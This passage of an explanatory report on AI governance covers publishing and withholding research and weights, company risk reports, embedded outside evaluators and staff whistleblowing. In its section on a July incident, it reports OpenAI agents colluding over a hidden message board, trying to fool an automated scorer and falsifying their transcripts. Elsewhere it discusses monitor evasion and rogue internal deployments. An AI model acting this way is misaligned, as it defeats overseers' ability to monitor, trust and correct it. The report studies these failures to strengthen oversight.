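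For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the safeguard requirement to focus on monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This would be a demanding test for OpenAI itself, which acknowledges that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. The test would also need protection against gaming, since a developer could train a model to write reassuring explanations that do not reflect how it reached its decisions.

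The proposal does not name a body to set the thresholds, inspect the models or penalise a company that passes a limit too early. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. If each company interprets them for its own models, a shared limit will have the same weakness as the frameworks it is meant to strengthen.

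## Publishing, delaying or withholding research and model weights

A safety framework governs how a company handles its own model. The company must also decide how much to publish about how it built the model, and whether to release the model's weights. Publishing research lets outsiders check the results and build on them. But careless developers and criminals can read the research too, and publication can't be reversed.

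### Safety methods, capability methods and weights

The arguments for and against publishing depend on what a developer would publish. Safety methods make a model behave better or help people find out whether it does. Capability methods produce models that can do more or are cheaper to train, and weights are the finished model itself.

| | Who gains | Who could misuse it | Can the company undo it? |
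|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Other developers and outside researchers | People trying to evade a monitor they have read about | No, but the harm is usually small |
| Capability methods | Rival developers and universities | Developers with large computers and weak safeguards | No, but using the method takes money and skill |
| Model weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone with suitable hardware | No, because copies remain in circulation |

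The case for publishing is strongest for safety methods. A small developer that can't afford its own alignment team can copy a monitoring technique from a larger one, which loses little by sharing it. But a detailed description of a monitor may help people evade it, and future models may learn about the monitor from their training data.

The main danger of publishing methods for making models more capable is that less careful developers catch up, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. A rival with a large data centre could use a more efficient training method within months, while a lone criminal could do almost nothing with it. Publishing weights is more directly dangerous because a person can run them without knowing how to build a model, and can often remove the safeguards with some further training.

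Some research, such as RLHF, belongs in two rows of the table. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts such work in its own category, "alignment capabilities", and defends it as real safety research because later safety methods build on it. A company that shares safety methods but withholds capability methods needs somebody to classify such work, and can justify either publishing or withholding it.

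### When disclosure helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) notes that published research can help some people misuse a technology and help others protect against misuse. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible, and partly on whether attackers would discover the same thing without the publication.

Computer security researchers have long disclosed the flaws they find in programs, typically by telling the company that makes the program first and publishing the details later. Disclosure often favours defence here, because one patch can protect everybody who installs it and attackers might have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had taken this conclusion from computer security, although it may not hold for AI.

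If researchers publish a method for writing convincing fake messages, attackers need nothing else to use it, but banks, employers and families each have to learn to be suspicious. Nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a well-written email the way they would patch a software flaw. But if criminals already have such a method, keeping it out of journals mainly leaves defenders ignorant.

Releasing a model can also help attackers more than disclosing what it produces. By 2026 some models could find serious flaws in widely used software. Reporting those flaws to the software's makers is ordinary disclosure, with the usual advantages for defence. Publishing the weights of the model that found them would let attackers keep finding new ones, including in old software that nobody maintains.

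### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a result keeps it from other people only until they find it themselves. If a company delays publication by *D* months and others would rediscover the result after *R* months, then

time gained = the smaller of *D* and *R*

We can roughly estimate *R* from the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

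This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of resampled comparisons. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag rises to six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Public benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models* reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Adjusting the four-month estimate by that factor would give a lag of nearly eight months.

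| Estimate used for *R* | Lag in months | Gained by a six-month delay | Gained by never publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stricter test | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cyber capabilities | 6–7 | 6 | 6–7 |
| Main estimate adjusted for private tests | Nearly 8 | 6 | Nearly 8 |

On the main estimate, a company that keeps a result secret for ever gains no more time than one that publishes after four months.

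This use of the lag has several limits. Epoch AI compares whole models, which combine many methods, but a rival might think of one particular method next week or not for years. The lag is also measured from the closed model's release, after which rivals can study its answers and even train on them. A result that the company keeps entirely to itself may take rivals longer to reproduce. On the other hand, the estimate ignores closed rivals, who may be only weeks behind. The lag also depends on how much companies publish, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if the whole industry became more secretive.

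The lag between open and closed models also varies widely around the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

A company also gains less from withholding a result when it has many rivals, unless the rivals who find the result keep it secret as well. Suppose ten groups each have a 5% chance of finding the result in any given month. The chance that at least one succeeds that month is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so the average wait is about two and a half months. With a single rival, it would be 20 months.

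A delay has lasting value only if somebody uses the time to repair flaws; otherwise it only postpones the harm. If software makers can repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 41% are left after four months and 21% after seven.

### Safety or commercial advantage

Withholding research often serves both safety and profit, so a company's stated reason for doing it is weak evidence of its actual motive. But the two motives sometimes lead to different decisions. A company concerned with safety would withhold a dangerous result even if it had no commercial value, and would publish a harmless one that embarrassed its own product. A company protecting its market would do the reverse. Giving up revenue to keep something private is also some evidence of a safety motive.

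#### OpenAI

When OpenAI adopted its Charter in 2018, it was publishing most of its AI research. In the Charter, it said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. That clause does not mention competition. It also does not specify which results are too dangerous to publish, so almost any amount of secrecy would be consistent with it.

OpenAI first withheld a prominent model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report by OpenAI, describes a staged release. The company published the smallest version in February and a version with 355 million weights in May, followed by versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion weights. According to *The Gradient of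 Generative AI Release* (2023), the four stages took nine months, during which OpenAI did research internally and with outside partners.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose of staged release as buying time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The company can also learn from how people use a small model before it publishes a larger one. This works best if the danger grows gradually with size. If only the largest model writes well enough to fool people, a year without problems from the smaller ones is little evidence that the largest will be safe.

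OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and gave this as one reason for releasing the larger versions. There are at least three possible explanations for the finding. The delay may have given people time to prepare, GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or OpenAI may have missed the misuse that occurred. Misuse is hard to detect because text written by a model carries no label, and the developer has no record of what people do with published weights on their own computers. Nobody can say how much harm the staged release prevented, because nobody knows what people would have done with the full version in February.

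Safety explains this case better than profit does, because OpenAI did not yet sell access to its models and eventually gave the full version away. Critics could still suspect it of seeking publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive.

Staged release also fails if the model's weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

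OpenAI's safety and commercial motives have been harder to separate since ChatGPT became a major product. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, as saying in 2023 that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so openly. He argued that it makes no sense to open-source a technology that will become extremely powerful. This safety argument fits the Charter, but by then publishing would also have helped competitors. OpenAI has more recently released perplexity figures, which show rivals how far its models have progressed but not how OpenAI made that progress.

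One way to test the safety explanation is to look at old capability methods. Once every serious rival has a method, publishing it gives away little commercial advantage and adds little danger. A company that still kept such methods private would need another reason, such as the time it takes to write papers.

#### Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to a summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), some papers had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals before they could publish. Nolan (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the six-month embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

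The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the changes were meant to protect the company's lead. DeepMind did not deny changing its rules, but said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

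The papers DeepMind reportedly blocked suggest commercial motives. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays claims that the company blocked some papers outright, including comparisons unfavorable to its Gemini models. A paper showing that a rival's model performs better poses no obvious danger to the public. DeepMind also reportedly stopped some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems. The reported reason was fear of seeming hostile, though there might be a good safety reason to delay such a paper until the other company has fixed the problem.

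Google was already restricting publication in 2023, when Fox Business, citing the Washington Post, reported that its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in products. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that "so much commercial pressure" meant companies could not share some research as openly. He called this a shame but understandable.

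The length of the embargo fits this explanation. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so six months was about twice the typical lead. A paper would often be much less useful to competitors by the time it appeared. An embargo designed for safety would more naturally end when a defence was ready, so its length would vary widely.

It is unclear whether the embargo slowed anyone down. Hassabis thinks companies' growing secrecy is slowing progress across the industry, which he says may be good because society has much to work out before AGI arrives. But Albergotti reports that people at leading companies usually tell him secrecy makes no difference, since staff change jobs so often that their employers might as well publish. Neither side has quantified the effect. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai,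 told The Next Web she doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. If she is right, the rules will also hinder research in medicine and biology.

Secrecy may also drive researchers away. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

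The embargo is probably not the main reason people are leaving DeepMind. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the chance to own shares before OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, more than to any other company, even though Anthropic says its practice is not to publish capability research either. The departures may still weaken the embargo, because people take what they know with them.

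#### Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it generally does not publish capability research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It publishes much of its safety research. OpenAI's Charter predicted a similar policy, but Anthropic describes its policy as current practice and applies it to a whole category of research.

A company that cared only about profit would also keep its best training methods from competitors, so the policy is not evidence of motive. Anthropic's delay in releasing its first model is more informative. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to offer Claude to the public after other companies' models had come closer to matching it. Anthropic gave up a chance to be early to market, which a purely commercial company would have been unlikely to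 do, though Anthropic may not have known how large the market was.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic did not keep to this restraint. According to a summary of the post, the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, beginning with Claude 3 Opus. The claim rests largely on one author's account of what people understood, and the 2023 statement promised only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new abilities. But the criticism identifies a real weakness, because a company that releases a leading model shows competitors what is possible and gives them answers to learn from, even if it never publishes a paper.

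Anthropic held back a model again in April 2026. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners. Anthropic's tests had shown that the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company hoped the partners would find the flaws in their own software before hackers did.

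In this case, the delay gives defenders time, and they are using it. OpenAI was reportedly finishing a similar product that week, so Anthropic could not expect to be alone for long. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, planned to start with selected partners. Defenders have until one company makes such abilities widely available, even if a second company develops them sooner.

Bloomberg pointed to other possible reasons for the limited release. Mythos was expensive to run when Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand, and restricting access made it harder for competitors, particularly in China, to train their own models on its answers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expected companies to withhold their best models for a mixture of such reasons. The timing of wider access could help show which reason mattered most. If Anthropic was mainly short of computing power, it would widen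 access as new chips arrived, whether or not software makers had finished their repairs.

Anthropic also chose who received the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". Researchers who depend on the developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a developer choosing alone may overlook groups who would find different problems.

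### The debate over open weights

Meta and the French company Mistral have been the best-known Western advocates of open weights. In a July 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that customers can adapt an open model, run it on their own computers and avoid depending on one supplier. He also argued that open models should be safer, because many people can examine them and no single company controls the technology. Mistral leaves safety controls to its customers.

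Zuckerberg openly gave commercial reasons for releasing Meta's models. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's system. If Meta released models for these reasons, we would expect it to withhold one it could profitably sell. Epoch AI's data lists Muse Spark, which Meta introduced in April 2026, as available only through an online interface and not as open weights. This fits the commercial explanation but doesn't prove it, since a more capable model is also more dangerous to publish.

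The best evidence for releasing model weights comes from safety research. Researchers outside Anthropic used open models to reproduce its findings on the J-space, and both sides of the argument over readable neurons also relied on open models. This work required access to the models' activations, which a chat window doesn't provide. These are only examples, and nobody can count the studies that researchers abandoned because they lacked access. Open models are also somewhat less capable than the leading ones, so they may lack the faults that matter most.

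Evidence on misuse is more limited, and there appears to be no public estimate of how much harm open language models have caused beyond what people would have done with other tools. Developers that publish weights would struggle to make one because they can't see what people do with their copies. A company that sells access can at least count the dangerous requests it blocks.

How much danger a release adds depends on what is already available. OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the open model scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. Eleven days before OpenAI published the open model, the Chinese company Alibaba had published a Qwen model that scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap, but OpenAI's release probably gave attackers little general ability that they could not already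 download. The same reasoning would not justify being the first to publish a model with a new and dangerous skill. Companies can also use it to defend their releases by pointing to each other, much as they do when they explain why they won't pause alone.

People who oppose open weights on safety grounds also have to account for how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2026, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. It would still have been available if Meta or Mistral had stopped publishing weights.

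### Models that never leave the company

Companies now disclose less about the models they do release. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, Albergotti (2024) reported that leading developers were asking employees to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Daniel Zhang of Stanford University told him that large companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models had become the least transparent, according to *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (Anews, 2026).

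Developers may never release some models. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026) relays an Axios report from November, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones but were not yet sure these were safe to release widely. People at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

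A company that withholds a model can still share some of what the model produces. OpenAI used an unreleased model to help generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and a mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Sharing works less well for business plans or computer programs, because hidden faults in them are harder to rule out.

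Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless somebody steals it. It doesn't prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the attacking agents included unreleased models. It also lets the company's staff use abilities that nobody else has, including for AI research, so competitors and governments may not know how far ahead the company is. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may understate the lead of closed developers because it covers only models with enough public test results.

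## Risk reports, outside evaluators and staff who speak up

When a company doesn't release its most capable models, outsiders have few ways to learn how dangerous those models are. The company can publish its own account or let outsiders examine its work. If it does neither, its staff can speak up, though they often face personal consequences for doing so.

### What companies publish about their own risks

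A system card covers one model at its release and usually includes results from tests of dangerous abilities and alignment, along with the safeguards the company added. A risk report covers a period and can include models that only staff use. An incident report explains a single failure after it happens. The company writes all three, and outsiders can check only what it shows them.

California's SB 53 makes some of this compulsory. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material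 they removed and why. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not prescribe particular tests, so companies can comply while producing very different amounts of evidence.

Anthropic publishes more than this. Its second risk report, which it cited in August 2026 as grounds for not pausing, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that two of the four risk ratings rose, though neither went above "low". The rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, because Anthropic found a gap in its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its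 models had reached the top of its best tests.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted that risk reports would be useful, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it could have kept quiet. He adds that this assumes Anthropic did not leave out the worst ones.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores how completely companies describe their models. It uses 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used in training, and gives one point for each that the company satisfies. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what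 happens after release.

The researchers concluded that transparency had got worse, but they had also changed some indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Adding low-scoring companies lowers the average even if no company becomes more secretive. If ten companies average 58 and five new ones score 10 each, the average falls to 42. The index also counts disclosures without weighing their importance, so a company could score well without ever revealing anything as serious as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

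### How far outsiders can look

Outside evaluation takes several forms, which differ mainly in how much the evaluators can see.

| Form | Example | What evaluators examine | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a finished model | METR's evaluation of GPT-5 | The model's abilities and behaviour around its release | Accidents during training or internal use |
| Review of a company's risk report | METR's reviews for Anthropic | The company's argument and the evidence behind it | Facts the company left out or never found |
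| Embedded evaluation | METR's team at Anthropic since October 2026 | Much of what the company's own risk staff can see | Subjects the agreement excludes |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on tests of a finished model. Such tests miss accidents that happen before release, and models may recognise that they are being tested. The tests also don't cover the company's monitoring and procedures, on which the risk partly depends. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had a stake in the argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, since the model behind most of it was never meant for release.

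#### Reviewing a company's own argument

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. METR (2025) examined a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. A later review examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how its staff used its models.

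METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor judges of such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and in its argument it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

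Small surveys leave a lot of room for error. Suppose 15 employees answer and none thinks the model could do their job. If they are a random sample, as many as 18% of all staff could still think it could, at 95% confidence. With so few answers, it also matters how the company counts a single missing one.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. After reviewing Anthropic's planned changes to the text, METR still judged in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion.

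METR also carried out its own broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

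#### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents did something close to this when they organised the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate. The investigators were to have two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

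OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

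OpenAI had already disclosed the message board, and the investigators established how large and organised the effort was. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some acted as recruiters, persuading agents that were low on budget to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

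The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many believed their tasks were impossible. OpenAI agreed in its own report that this seemed to have driven the models to cheat, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Locking up the solutions would therefore do little to stop agents trying to tamper with the scorer.

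Some agents also falsified the records that investigators depend on. They found a way to replace part of the system that ran their commands, so that a transcript could show one command when the agent had run another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These were obvious, small-scale trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler falsification.

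The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that its analyses often adopted the viewpoint of the agent being analysed, and they could not be sure that the model was honest.

The agreement prevented the investigators from assessing some of the most important questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded agents' use of message boards in training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Several readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*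 on the forum LessWrong praised the work but thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One objected to calling it independent, since OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite the investigators again.

These criticisms of the terms are fair, but the findings are still more informative than a company's account alone, partly because the investigators described what they could not check.

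#### The September pledges

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

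Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. The architecture exception could matter because architectural changes can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

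OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements did not give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of late September and did not mention Altman's pledge. It called the agreements a first phase, so it may still widen access. By late November, Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge and OpenAI had carried out a weaker version of its own.

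Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising this work around developers' specific safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or refute each claim, then report on it publicly. For example, a company might claim to monitor every agent that uses tools. Before July, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could have refuted such a claim, because the company was not monitoring every training run and test. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings do not affect the company's decisions.

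### Who pays and who can cut the text

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, in line with its usual policy, but it received free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators say they could not have done similar work in the time without AI. A company that supplies the computing power can therefore limit how much outside investigators learn, even if it doesn't pay them.

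Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly and is discussing trials with nonprofit evaluators, which would use the nonprofits' own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears not to meet that standard, because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture is too large to depend on one client's fee, but it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well.

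Nonprofits avoid that conflict but have to raise money elsewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Developers could pay into a common fund and let somebody else choose the evaluators. A company would then no longer directly pay the evaluators who examine it, though it would still control their access.

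Companies can also influence what evaluators publish. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR removed some long extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation, said that no redaction had affected the conclusions.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions that the text did not mention. Such a statement lets readers know when a company has hidden something important, even if they cannot learn what it was.

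Anthropic has less control over METR's reports. According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic cannot forbid publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. However, the company divides its evaluators into three tiers, and some need permission to publish. Readers can therefore tell little from the phrase "embedded evaluator" about how freely an evaluator can speak.

Evaluators may also soften their findings to keep their access. METR's experience at Anthropic is some evidence against this, because METR publicly called the company's evidence inadequate in May and gained much wider access in October. But this is one case, and a company that disliked criticism might choose a different evaluator.

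### Staff who speak up

Staff can notice problems that a report omits and an evaluator never thinks to ask about, but they also have more to lose by speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel departing staff's vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up his shares so that he could still criticise OpenAI. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released most former staff from their promises.

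In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter, in which they argued that AI companies had substantial private information about the limits of their systems and safeguards. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, the signatories did not trust the companies to share it voluntarily. Robson (2024), in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*, reports that they asked companies to let former employees raise concerns about risk with the public.

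#### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post* that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. One of his reasons was that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

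Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans* (Abraham and Kalia, 2026). Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind's safety team in July, gave a similar warning days later.

These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe but weaker evidence about the risk itself, because nobody has the data to calculate a figure like 10%. They also did not reveal a particular fault that outsiders could investigate. Still, a policymaker may reasonably want to know that people inside the companies are this worried.

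#### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees disputing the dismissals.

Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express reports that he believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

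Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says the company had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. The three also deny being the source for an article about OpenAI's less monitorable model designs.

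OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that there was a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It did not publish details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

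Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule and also be an inconvenient critic. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time during the investigation. If so, an employee could more easily have overstepped in good faith, and it is harder to accept that every policy was clear. METR might be able to say what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment. The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI retaliated or whether the dismissals were justified.

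The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking up, whatever the reason for them. An employee who doesn't know which conversation broke the rules may avoid outsiders altogether. Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, CNBC reported. Such fear would weaken embedded evaluation too, because Wijk and colleagues had depended on OpenAI researchers being forthcoming.

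The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* lists keeping such partnerships among their recommendations. OpenAI said it agreed with them, and its November agreement with METR shows that it did not end the partnership.

#### Lifetime silence at Google DeepMind

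In October, Sofia Liguori, a former Google DeepMind employee, told the BBC that she had ignored restrictions in her contract in order to speak against Google building military AI. Staff in Britain then checked their own contracts and found clauses banning them for life from criticising the company. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* relays this from the Washington Post, which reviewed the contracts and interviewed two current employees. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job.

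Google replied that it would not enforce the clause against former employees. British law already protects whistleblowers who speak in the public interest, so Google might not have been able to enforce it in such cases. One employee therefore thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". A Google spokesperson said the company had always encouraged open discussion of safety, and had recently removed the part that applied after employment ended from contracts for new staff. Current staff want that part removed from existing contracts too, which is reasonable because a company can change its mind about enforcement more easily than it can change a signed contract.

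#### What the law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself, and may not punish them for doing so. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists, and must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody inside the company with authority over them or power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

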